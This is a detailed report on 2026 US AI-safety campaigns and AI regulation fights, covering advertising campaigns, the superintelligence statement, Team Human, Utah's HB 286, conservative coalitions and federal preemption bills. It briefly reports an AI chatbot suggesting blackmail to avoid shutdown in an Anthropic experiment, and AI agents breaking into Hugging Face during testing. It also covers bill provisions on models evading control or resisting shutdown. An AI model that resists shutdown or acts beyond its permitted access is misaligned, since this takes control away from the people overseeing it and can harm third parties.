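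The task force lasted nine months. In a memo of October 13, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which mainly coordinates action against criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new task force took over the old one's staff and open matters. Trump's order had made challenging state AI laws the old task force's "sole responsibility". The new one has six duties, and the old task force's work is mentioned in half of one of them, according to the memo as quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

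## The Future of Life Institute's campaign for a mass audience

The arguments over preemption had mostly reached people who follow Congress professionally. On February 9, 2026, a month after the Justice Department set up its task force against state AI laws, the Future of Life Institute started an advertising campaign for the general public. Hardin (2026) announced the campaign, "Protect What's Human," in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, and said the institute could spend up to $8 million on it, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. At that level, it would cost at least eight times as much as the Alliance for Secure AI's six-figure campaign in Washington. The institute wrote its spots for conservatives and liberals together, whereas the Alliance had used different spots for each group.

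### The spots, the states and Megan Garcia

The two spots each last 60 seconds. In "Wisdom", which is about childhood, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and whether it will be able to think for itself. In "Hands", the narrator says that "our hands built America" and that no machine can be proud of its labor or give a boy a sense of right and wrong. The closing text is "Protect what's human, regulate AI", according to Combs in *'Protect what's human'*.

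Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to ‘protect what’s human’* describes ads showing children riding bikes and playing guitar, farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, and parents talking to their children. The ads combine pride in manual work, which would suit a union meeting, with teaching a son right from wrong, which would suit a church, so voters in either party have little reason to think the ads are meant for someone else.

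The institute planned to start by spending a six- or seven-figure sum in each state. In North Carolina it spent $1.2 million on television, streaming and online ads, or about 11 cents per resident. According to Hardin's announcement, the institute chose the states because several were considering new AI laws. All five were also due to elect a senator in November, and the institute promised in the announcement to show voters where policymakers disagreed with them about AI.

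But the quoted lines do not name any policymaker or bill, which made the campaign much easier for a charity to run. A charity under the numerical limit may spend at most $250,000 a year on grassroots lobbying, and an $8 million campaign asking viewers to call legislators about a bill would have exceeded that 32 times over. Because "Regulate AI" does not refer to specific legislation, the institute could treat the ads as public education. The ads also did not mention candidates, so the federal reporting rules for broadcasts shortly before an election did not apply.

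Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign, adding a specific case to the general loss described in its ads. She had already testified before Congress and had also opposed the ten-year moratorium. She sued Character.ai and Google, and later settled out of court. In the launch announcement, she says that families, teachers and doctors should care for children, and that the technology must come "back under human control before it's too late".

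Politicians of either party would find it hard to dismiss a bereaved mother the way they might dismiss a rival company or an ideologue. But her case supports rules for companion chatbots much more directly than rules for the most capable models, because the chatbot her son used could harm him without being smarter than a person.

The Future of Life Institute describes the advertisements as the start of a "pro-human movement" to keep AI safe and under human control. In March, Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with the institute on a course for crisis counselors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companions. The institute later brought more than 650 leaders and advocates to Washington for a one-day Pro-Human Assembly. Neither effort shows whether the ads worked, and the institute does not appear to have published a final total for the ads or any results from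 them. It could have learned a good deal about their effect by polling one of the five states and a similar state without the ads, before and after they ran.

### Does the campaign hide what the institute fears most?

The institute exists mainly to prevent extreme, large-scale risks, and it wants a ban on superintelligence. A viewer in Iowa could see both spots without learning either fact. The launch announcement gives little more information, mentioning "extreme large-scale risks" only in the standard paragraph about the institute at the end.

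There is an obvious practical reason for this. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports a finding by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. "Hands" and "Wisdom" deal with the two higher-ranked concerns. (Experiments that compare catastrophic messages with everyday ones are a better test than a ranking, since people can rank a danger low and still respond to a good argument about it.)

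Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, also offers a principled reason for treating family, work and human survival as parts of one problem. He told Cardinal & Pine that companies are building AI specifically to replace people, "not just in jobs" but as companions, therapists and lovers. On this view, a company that builds a system able to do everything its employees do has also built one they may be unable to control.

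The argument works better for jobs than for companionship. A system that could replace most workers would have to be very capable, and the institute fears very capable systems. But a much less capable chatbot can make a teenager dependent on it, so Congress could solve that problem without slowing the race to superintelligence.

The charge of concealment is too strong, though. In the same interview, given before the ads aired, Aguirre spoke of risks to "the human race as a whole" and said there was only "a year or two to get a handle on things". The Future of Life Institute's action page, *Protect what's human*, opens with a warning about "increasingly powerful and uncontrollable AI systems". Anyone who looked up the sponsor would soon find out what it feared. But the complaint is fair about the ads themselves, because they leave out why the institute paid for them and most people don't look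 up the sponsor of a television ad.

Whether this matters depends on what "regulate AI" leads to. Aguirre wants outsiders to test AI systems before companies release them, much as regulators review new drugs, and he calls this the "bare minimum". Such testing could serve both aims, since an examiner could check whether a chatbot makes suicidal thoughts more common and whether the underlying model can help someone build a weapon.

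A legislature could also respond to the slogan with only an age limit for companion chatbots, and voters who had seen only the ads would have little reason to feel cheated. Winning support for children's safety can hurt the institute's cause by strengthening politicians who would trade away frontier laws to protect children. Senator Blackburn's short-lived deal with Ted Cruz, for example, was meant to spare laws protecting children but not frontier laws.

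Testing before release doesn't prevent an AI system from doing harm during the tests. OpenAI's agents were still in a test environment when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A drug can't leave the laboratory and cause harm by itself, so Aguirre's comparison is least helpful for the danger that most concerns his institute.

### The superintelligence statement

The institute's previous large public effort had centered on that danger. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably and strong public support. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) notes that the statement concerns only systems that would far surpass people at practically every cognitive task, so someone could sign it and still welcome most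 uses of AI. By the time the Center for AI Safety covered the statement in its newsletter that autumn, 50,000 people had signed it.

The list of signatories was the institute's main evidence that the idea belonged to neither party. The Future of Life Institute groups them by the kind of authority they have. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, come first, followed by Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as "leading media voices". The list continues with Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson. Five Nobel laureates, a former president of Ireland, several actors and Prince Harry also signed.

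Hinton and Bengio counter the suspicion that the fear is unscientific. Bannon and Beck can reach conservatives who distrust scientists and would distrust Rice even more. Rice makes the request look respectable to Democrats in national security. Prince Harry adds little expertise, but newspapers that would otherwise ignore a letter about machine learning will cover it if he signs.

The Alliance had also used Bannon's voice, but only for conservative viewers. The institute's list includes both Bannon and Rice, and everyone who reads it sees both names. This protects the institute from the charge of telling each side something different, but either name may put some readers off.

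The second condition made the text easier for such different people to sign. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still believe that a few companies should not make such a large decision without the public's consent. The statement also does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, how anyone would measure public support, or whether Congress or the states should act. A bill would have to settle these questions, which divide Republicans from Democrats and sometimes the AI-risk groups from one another.

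Some conservatives see cross-party lists of this kind as a disguise. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a polemic from the right, accuses a different group, Humans First, of using Bannon's and Beck's signatures for "bipartisan optics" to hide its ties to the Center for AI Safety and to donors in effective altruism. The article raises a fair question about who pays, but it is less convincing on whether the conservatives meant what they signed. Bannon had used his own program to fight the moratorium, and he later signed the May 2026 letter to Trump about testing powerful models.

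In March 2026 the institute and its allies combined the two approaches in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The organizations behind it include the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. Its text, reproduced on the petition page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence and adds a requirement for an off-switch and a rule against systems that can resist shutdown. The institute's allies could therefore read its most ambitious request before they endorsed the rest. The preamble covers childhood, family, faith and community, much like the ads.

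The wording used to promote the declaration varied by audience. Ekō, a progressive campaign group, collected signatures through a page titled *Pro Human Declaration*. There it accused "tech billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of infiltrating government to keep AI unregulated, and said they wanted to make the rich "even more filthy rich". The page lists the declaration's five headings, but its appeal does not mention the ban on superintelligence, so someone could sign out of anger at billionaires and be counted as supporting the ban.

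### Team Human

The Center for AI Safety took a more direct approach in the autumn of 2026, after a month in which the risk of extinction was regularly in the news. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then called for slower development. On October 3, a campaign called Team Human asked the public to sign a statement that begins, "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it." The signatories call for a global slowdown through international agreements.

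The demand on Team Human's campaign website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, is to "slow down AI". Under the proposal, governments would track the specialized chips that developers need and restrict how and when companies build new systems. The United States, China and other major nations would agree to slow down together, under a watchdog modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries keep their nuclear commitments. The site links to the superintelligence statement and claims to join its signatories, but a slowdown would affect the models that companies are training now, while the statement would prohibit a kind of system that does not yet exist.

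The campaign's messengers are online creators with large followings. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, counts more than 60 of them, including Mark Rober, who makes engineering videos, and Kurzgesagt, a science animation channel. The campaign credits them with more than 300 million subscribers. Rober accounts for 83 million of these. Diario TI cautions that the total does not represent separate people, since one viewer can follow several channels, and that following a creator does not mean agreeing with a petition.

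ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has shown why AI-risk groups want such partners. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn a total of just over 8,000 views, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute also pays for this kind of work. It has funded 30 projects through a digital media program and plans to spend $100,000 a month on it, or $1.2 million a year, the same as its advertising budget for North Carolina.

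Creators' own incentives can distort the message. Drew Spartz, one of Team Human's three founders, runs a channel about AI danger called Species. His video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

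According to Diario TI, Team Human says it did not pay creators to sign. It acknowledges that the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors videos on AI safety, which creators must label as sponsored. The distinction is reasonable, but a creator who hopes for another sponsorship has some reason to join the sponsor's campaign.

Team Human is the campaign most open about catastrophe, but it depends on people who joined for other reasons. Its front page names human extinction at the end of a list that begins with fake content, deepfakes and artists who must compete with copies of themselves. The site displays three creators' reasons for signing. The maker of Joseph's Machines cites the Hugging Face attack. Lindsay Nikole says she signed to protect the environment and worries about critical thinking and creativity, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. Neither Nikole nor Hoyos mentions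 losing control of AI. A slowdown might help with their concerns, but rules on data centers or labels for AI-generated videos would address them more directly.

| | Protect What's Human | Superintelligence statement | Team Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2026 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
| Announced cost | Up to $8 million | None | None |
| Messengers | Narrators, with Garcia as an advocate | Scientists, political figures and celebrities | More than 60 online creators |
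| Audience | Residents of five states | The general public and the press | Creators' followers worldwide |
| Main danger | Machines replacing people at work and at home | AI far more capable than humans | Losing control of AI |
| Request | "Regulate AI" | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | A global slowdown by treaty |

Timing may explain the difference in wording between the first and last of these campaigns as much as strategy does. In February, a television viewer who heard that AI might kill everyone had only the advertiser's word for it. By October, the heads of the companies had publicly asked for a slowdown, and Team Human could quote them. Team Human's success or failure would therefore be little evidence of whether the institute should have mentioned extinction in February.

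Paid advertising also let the institute choose which voters to reach, down to the state. Team Human's followers are spread around the world, and many viewers of Rober or the family channels on the list are probably too young to vote. The campaign partly makes up for this by asking for a postal code so it can send each signature to the signer's representative, and the Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to legislators. But a North Carolina state lawmaker can respond to a call to "regulate AI" with a bill, while Team Human's demand requires the US and Chinese governments to agree. In September, Trump had called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only benefit China.

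## Campaigns among Republicans and the Utah frontier AI bill

In June 2025 a Republican senator could oppose the moratorium without opposing the president, because Trump made no public statement on it before the vote. By the end of the year he had asked Congress to preempt state AI laws and signed an executive order against them. After that, a Republican who defended such a law was defying the party's leader and might have to explain that to primary voters.

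Groups such as Encode could offer that legislator a draft bill, a lobbyist and a favorable poll, but much less protection against the charge that AI regulation is a left-wing project. Encode began as a youth campaign against unfair algorithms, and several of its staff had worked for Democrats. Organizations with conservative leaders could answer the charge more easily. They could also talk to Republican politicians, who mattered most because they decided which bills came to a vote in Congress and in many state capitals.

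In March 2026, conservative family groups and child-safety advocates started Alliance for a Better Future. In July, Public First Action, the election-focused nonprofit headed by Brad Carson, started a project for Republicans. Before either effort began, the White House had pressed its own party hard over a bill in Utah.

### What HB 286 would have required

Doug Fiefia, a Republican who joined the Utah House in January 2025, wrote HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, and introduced it in January 2026. Before joining the House, he managed technology sales at Workday and Google. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes him as a first-generation American whose parents came from Tonga. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the amended text of the bill, classifies companies by computing power,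 revenue and users.

| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer (at least 10^26 operations used in training) | Make no materially misleading statements about the risks; do not punish employees who report dangers |
| Large frontier developer (also at least $500 million in annual revenue) | Publish a safety plan for catastrophic risks; publish a risk summary before each new frontier model; report safety incidents within 15 days; report every three months on risks from models used inside the company |
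| Large frontier developer whose chatbot has at least 1 million monthly users and is likely to attract minors | Also publish a child protection plan, and a summary of risks to children before a new model goes into the chatbot |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The safety plan would have to explain how the company tests for these dangers, uses outside assessors, and protects unreleased models from theft.

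The child-safety duties are based on comparing a chatbot's conduct with a person's. For example, suppose a chatbot with two million users encourages a 15-year-old to hurt himself. If a person who said the same things would be considered to have recklessly caused injury, the company must report the incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days of discovering it.

These duties are fairly light. Each company would write its own plan, and the state could not reject a weak one or stop a release. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but $1 million is only 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. The bill relied mainly on the risk of public embarrassment, since a company would have to publish its plan, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about whether it had followed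 it.

The child-protection part also left out many of the products that worried parents, because it applied only to developers that had both trained a frontier model and operated the chatbot. The maker of a small companion app that ran on another company's model would have had no obligations under the bill, however many teenagers used the app.

Axios noted that the bill resembled California's frontier law, which David Sacks had criticized as part of the patchwork of state laws. But if states copy one another, a developer can use much of the same safety plan in each. Fiefia's bill also allowed the state office to set alternative procedures if the federal government adopted equivalent or stricter reporting rules, so a company might have avoided duplicate reports. Even so, Utah would have had its own deadlines and definitions, and its own attorney general to interpret them.

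### The White House letter

The bill had early support. A House committee approved it unanimously, according to the law firm Mintz (2026), and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt endorsed it. Encode and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that lobbies for state frontier safety laws, also supported it. The two groups had commissioned a poll that found 90 percent of Utah voters in favor, and Fiefia cited that figure in his announcement, which Utah Policy carried as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

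On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". Axios obtained the letter and reported that it gave no legal reason. Officials had also talked to Fiefia several times without suggesting changes that would satisfy the administration. Trump's executive order had named only Colorado, so many people had expected the administration to target states run by Democrats.

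The House "circled" HB 286, or put it on hold, on February 5, a week before the letter, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), so the letter did not cause the hold. Private pressure could have contributed, since Axios reported on February 15 that White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. The letter then made it much harder for House leaders to lift the hold.

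Supporters of the bill responded publicly. Encode sent mass texts that accused "an unelected White House bureaucrat" of overriding the people of Utah and asked recipients to press their representatives. Other advocates bought billboards attacking Sacks. Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, said regulation should be left to the states.

The Institute for Family Studies (2026) accused the White House of breaking a promise to leave state child-safety rules alone. The complaint was partly fair, because HB 286 did contain such rules. But the bill also contained the frontier duties that the administration had disliked in California, and officials did not say which part they objected to. Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) reported that a separate bill on companion chatbots had passed the House and gone to the Senate while Fiefia's bill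 was stuck. Utah's Republicans could therefore act on chatbots and children without a frontier law, much as Senator Blackburn had been ready to do in her deal with Cruz.

In the first week of March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" by the pressure on Utah and other states. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) quotes their claim that state action was consistent with conservative principles and with Trump's own goals. They presented themselves as allies correcting his staff, which allowed legislators to sign without appearing to break with the president.

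The letter came too late for HB 286. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the White House memo for creating enough "confusion and conflicting opinions" to doom the bill. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the last action as March 6, when the House filed HB 286 with the bills that had not passed. The legislative record shows that it never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast later wrote that it died in the state Senate. It had no floor vote, so it is unknown how many Republicans would have supported it against the White House's wishes.

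### What Fiefia's primary shows

Fiefia was already running for the state Senate against Dan McCay, the Republican incumbent, and he made AI a central subject of his campaign. AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) describes his meeting with a dozen party activists in Riverton, where the talk usually covered water supplies, immigration and conspiracy theories about chemtrails. Fiefia wanted to start with AI, which he called "our biggest fight". He also attacked the money that AI super PACs and technology billionaires were putting into politics. On June 23 he won by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent.

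The result is good evidence that a Republican can defy the White House on AI without ending a political career. Fiefia had neither hidden the dispute nor apologized for it, and he beat an incumbent by 39 points among the voters most likely to punish disloyalty to the party. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded from that week's primaries that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic".

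The result is poor evidence that voters chose Fiefia because of AI. In an interview published as KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, explained the result without mentioning HB 286. He said that some voters resented McCay's part in designing the new state flag and others wanted a change. Fiefia was young, energetic and popular, and many voters already knew him because his House district covered some of the same territory as the Senate seat. He might have won for these reasons even if he had taken no position on AI.

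Anger about data centers makes the result harder to interpret. The same evening, Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate, lost his primary. Cann thought that race would not have been competitive without Stratos, a huge data center project planned for the state's rural northwest. But people who object to a data center's size and water use do not necessarily want OpenAI to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. And Karianne Lisonbee lost her challenge to Representative Blake Moore, who had not opposed Stratos, even though she made opposition to it a central issue.

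The race was not a clear test of super PAC money either. KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* reports that the two largest AI super PACs spent more than $1.3 million in Utah that month, but they spent it on congressional primaries. A pollster could have separated the effect of AI from other factors only by asking Fiefia's voters what they knew about his bill and whether it had changed their vote. Even then, one state Senate district would not represent Republicans in general.

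Fiefia told Axios he would keep working on AI policy in the Senate. The win gives him a longer term and a larger role, which may matter more to the groups that supported HB 286 than anything the result might show about voters' views.

### Florida, Nebraska and Tennessee

Florida's bill had a much more powerful sponsor than Utah's. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican with a national following, backed a bill that would have given parents control over their children's use of AI and barred systems from using anyone's likeness without permission. The state Senate passed it overwhelmingly, but House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, refused to bring it to a vote because he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. DeSantis put AI on the agenda of a special session in April, and by June he had signed some curbs into law. Semafor's *How a data center backlash is twisting Utah’s primary*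 describes them as focused on local control.

The nonprofits were more involved in Nebraska and Tennessee. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used public records to trace lobbying by Encode and the Secure AI Project in both states. In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other in early January, and on January 15 a Republican introduced a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety plans. By mid-March the groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying, a considerable sum in a state capital. In Tennessee, they again registered lobbyists before two Republicans introduced a similar bill, and also ran a local campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

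The administration tried to stop the bills in both states, as it had in Utah. According to AP, its resistance also stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri. It did not have to sue anyone, since a threat of legal action or lost funds can sway a legislature before there is any law to challenge. Republican legislators also worried about angering Trump.

Republicans outside Utah were also interested in AI rules. In Ohio, Representative Thad Claggett, who had signed the letter from the 50 lawmakers, was rewriting his bill to deny AI systems any form of legal personhood. He told Axios that he would ask the White House for its views only when the bill was ready.

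### Alliance for a Better Future

Seventeen days after HB 286 died, Alliance for a Better Future (ABF) opened in Washington, planning to spend at least $10 million in 2026. Build American AI's first campaign for a national rule had a budget of $10 million. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* reported that ABF's money would pay for federal and state lobbying as well as advertising. The White House had just published a framework for preempting state laws that it considered too burdensome. The framework left room for some rules on children and copyright, but ABF's founders wanted more.

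Janet Kelly, the chief executive, had been secretary of health and human resources under Glenn Youngkin, the Republican governor of Virginia. Tim Estes, the chairman, runs an AI company. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a think tank that wants conservatives to defer less to markets, chairs the policy council. In its launch release, Alliance for a Better Future (2026) lists nine organizations on the council, including the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and American Principles Project.

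Sacks had defended preemption as a way to stop "woke" rules from Democratic-run states, but the charge of wanting such rules was hard to make against the conservative Heritage Foundation. Kelly's and Estes's backgrounds were also evidence against the complaint that people who worry about AI dislike technology or know nothing about it. Kelly told Fox News that it was possible to make great AI with "American values, not just Silicon Valley values".

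Nearly everything ABF published at its launch focuses on children. Its video uses testimony to Congress from parents who blame chatbots for harm to their children, including suicide. The release quotes one of these parents, Mandi Furniss, and Brandon Guffey, a Republican legislator from South Carolina whose son died after sextortion, a crime in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate images. Guffey draws a comparison with social media, where he thinks lawmakers waited 20 years too long to act. His case is a reason to act early on AI, but it isn't evidence about what chatbots do.

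Workers come second in ABF's messaging, usually in the same sentence as children and before creators. The video describes a future in which AI exploits children, destroys jobs and gives a few executives too much power. ABF consistently casts the billionaires who run technology companies as the villains, and it highlighted a finding from its own launch poll that most voters think billionaires are buying off politicians.

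Supporters of preemption argue that state rules will let China win. Estes replies, "We cannot beat China by copying China's values". He never disputes that America should win the race, so a Republican who agrees with him can support safeguards and still be a hawk on China.

Catastrophic risk comes last and barely appears. The video includes the question of whether people will control AI or AI will control people, which the Future of Life Institute might have asked about superintelligence. But the next lines are about grieving families, suicide notes and online predators. Nobody in the launch material mentions biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer.

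The order suits the organizations on the council, most of which have spent years on pornography, marriage and children's safety online. It also affects what they ask for. ABF stresses that companies should be liable for the harm they cause. Liability can make a company more careful about harming one child, because the family can sue and the company can pay. It works less well against a disaster that causes more damage than any company could pay for, or that leaves nobody in a position to sue. HB 286 tried to deal with both kinds of danger. A coalition that puts children first could accept only the child-safety half of such a bill and count it as a success.

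### Public First Action's conservative project

Public First Action, which Anthropic backs, announced its own Republican project in July. The $15 million project is meant to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*). Its first week included more than $7 million in advertising. The ads featured Representative Byron Donalds of Florida and Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida.

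ABF began with parents and policy organizations. Public First Action spent its money on sitting politicians and used their records to present AI safeguards as an ordinary Republican position. This approach could reach conservatives who have never heard of the RAISE Act but may know and like a politician such as Tom Cotton.

The choice of politicians suggests that the ads were only partly meant to win elections. Cotton and Moody were on the federal ballot in 2026. Donalds was running for governor, so state election law applied to an ad about him instead of the FEC's rule. Hawley was not up for election, since Missouri had reelected him in 2024, but praising him could still reward him for opposing the moratorium and show other Republicans that they would be praised for doing the same.

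Donalds is the hardest of the four to explain. In February, Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, had promised $5 million to support his campaign for governor, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), so both sides in the fight over state AI laws were advertising for him. His views may have satisfied both, because a politician can support a single national standard that includes some safeguards. Or each side may just have wanted to be on good terms with a likely governor. Either way, a Florida voter who saw both sets of ads would have learned little about how Donalds would treat a state AI bill.

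### The Michigan spot for Mike Rogers

On September 18 an ad in Michigan praised Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the state's open Senate seat, and quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The election was 46 days away, within the FEC's 60-day window, so the ad was an electioneering communication if it aired on television, even if it didn't mention voting.

The sponsor then had 24 hours to report the ad, unless it had spent very little on such ads that year. If the ad had asked viewers to elect Rogers, it would have been an independent expenditure instead of an issue ad, and independent expenditures have their own reporting rules.

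A charity could not safely have paid for it, because praising a candidate less than seven weeks before an election looks very much like support. A 501(c)(4) could have, but the IRS might count the spending as election work.

An issue ad about a sitting senator has a purpose besides the election, because the senator will vote on bills and may respond to thanks or pressure. Rogers had left the House in 2015 and had no vote in September 2026. The ad could encourage him to keep his position if he won, or show other candidates that taking the same position would get them free airtime. But its most immediate effect would be on what Michigan voters thought of him.

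An ad like this can help a candidate even without a call to vote for him. It repeats his name and connects him with a cause many Democrats and independents also like. Because an outside group pays, his campaign can spend its own money on something else. Rogers may also look more trustworthy when someone outside his campaign praises him on a subject most viewers know little about.

Amodei adds authority because he builds the technology. The Alliance for Secure AI had used Musk in a similar way, but Amodei is a riskier choice for Republicans. A viewer who remembered Sacks's accusations against Anthropic and knew that the company gives money to Public First Action might suspect Anthropic of helping to choose the senators who would regulate it.

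### Who pays for the outreach to conservatives

The groups had faced suspicion about money since the Utah fight. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* argued that two groups with links to progressive politics had been "quietly stoking the flames" of a quarrel among Republicans. It cited different evidence for each group.

Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, said in 2023 that most of the group's funding came from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of Pierre Omidyar, a billionaire who supports liberal causes. Tax documents for 2024 list $125,000 from Hopelab, which belongs to the same network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, whose founders are large Democratic donors. Together, the two grants were a lot of money for an organization with three employees, and they support describing this part of its funding as "left-of-center."

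The only evidence connecting the Secure AI Project to Dustin Moskovitz's money is where its staff used to work. Nick Beckstead, who leads the project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, through which Moskovitz gives most of his money. Howie Lempel, another staff member, worked there for about a year. Moskovitz is a Democratic donor and one of the main funders of work on AI safety, so it would not be surprising if he had funded the project. But the project does not publish its donors, and its staff's past jobs do not prove that he did.

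Encode also gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign on January 14, days before he introduced HB 286. The Washington Examiner presents the payment as part of a pattern of Republican bills following the groups' arrival. The sequence would look the same if Fiefia had already decided to write the bill and Encode wanted to help an ally. A Secure AI Project analyst had registered as a lobbyist in Utah in October, so everyone involved had probably been discussing the bill for months. A private foundation cannot legally pay for election work, so the money should not have come from the Heising-Simons grant.

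The groups did not dispute the grants. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that Encode was nonpartisan and had worked with Ted Cruz and the Trump administration to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that it supported legislators from both parties, and that 91 percent of Republicans and 91 percent of Democrats favored HB 286. A spokesman later told the newspaper that public support for AI guardrails probably explained much of the interest elected officials had shown in the project.

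Billen's example is strong because few liberal groups that wanted only to divide Republicans would have helped Cruz pass a law. The polling is a weaker defense because Encode and its partner paid for it, and a bill's popularity doesn't show who drafted it or why. The Washington Examiner quotes a more careful version of the concern from Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits. In 2021, he wrote that he saw nothing inherently wrong with conservative organizations taking liberal money, but he advised skepticism when their positions moved left as the money arrived.

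By that standard, the evidence against the Republicans in Utah is thin. Nobody has shown that Fiefia held a different view before Encode's check, and he kept his position after the bill had died and the White House had made that position politically risky. The Institute for Family Studies had opposed the moratorium in 2025 for reasons consistent with its earlier work on family life. Encode is not disguising its politics, since its founder's history is easy to look up, although the newspaper reports that some old posts on immigration and racism have disappeared from its website.

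It is more useful to ask who funds the organizations that speak to Republicans as fellow conservatives. In its launch release, ABF complains of "billionaires" and of the hundreds of millions that companies are spending, but it does not name anyone who will supply its own eight-figure sum. Encode's grants from 2024 would cover barely 2 percent of the $10 million minimum, so they do not show where most of the money will come from. It could come from conservative family foundations, donors who fear catastrophic AI, or both.

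Public First Action has the same weakness. Anthropic's backing is public, but the group does not name its other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* draws an unfavorable comparison with Leading the Future, which discloses its donors, although its offshoot Build American AI does not. A Republican legislator can find out that OpenAI's president and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz fund the super PAC that opposes state AI laws. But if ABF offers to help him pass one, he has to ask its leaders who funds it and decide whether to believe them.

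## The Obernolte–Trahan bills of 2026, from a freeze to a floor

Representative Jay Obernolte had supported the ten-year moratorium in 2025 even though it came with no federal rules. In 2026 he tried to write those rules. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Obernolte searched for months for a Democrat to join him on a bill preempting state AI laws, and finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April, had motivated her to support the bill.

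Obernolte needed a Democrat because a preemption bill outside the budget process would face a filibuster in the Senate. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump had told his advisers to draft a preemption statute, and on March 20 the White House published a framework for one, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reported. Few Democrats were likely to vote for such a standard unless it also imposed duties on AI companies.

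Obernolte and Trahan published a draft with such duties in June and introduced a narrower bill in July. In November Trahan released an outline of a third version on her own.

| | White House framework, March 20 | Great American AI Act, June 4 | FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Trahan's outline, November 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Proposal to Congress | Discussion draft | Introduced bill, H.R. 9925 | Outline without bill text |
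| State laws displaced | Those the White House considers too burdensome | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Obligations on developers in three subjects: risk transparency, outside audits, incident reporting | Only laws less protective than the bill |
| Duration | Left to Congress | Three years unless renewed | No end date in the preemption section | Text not released |
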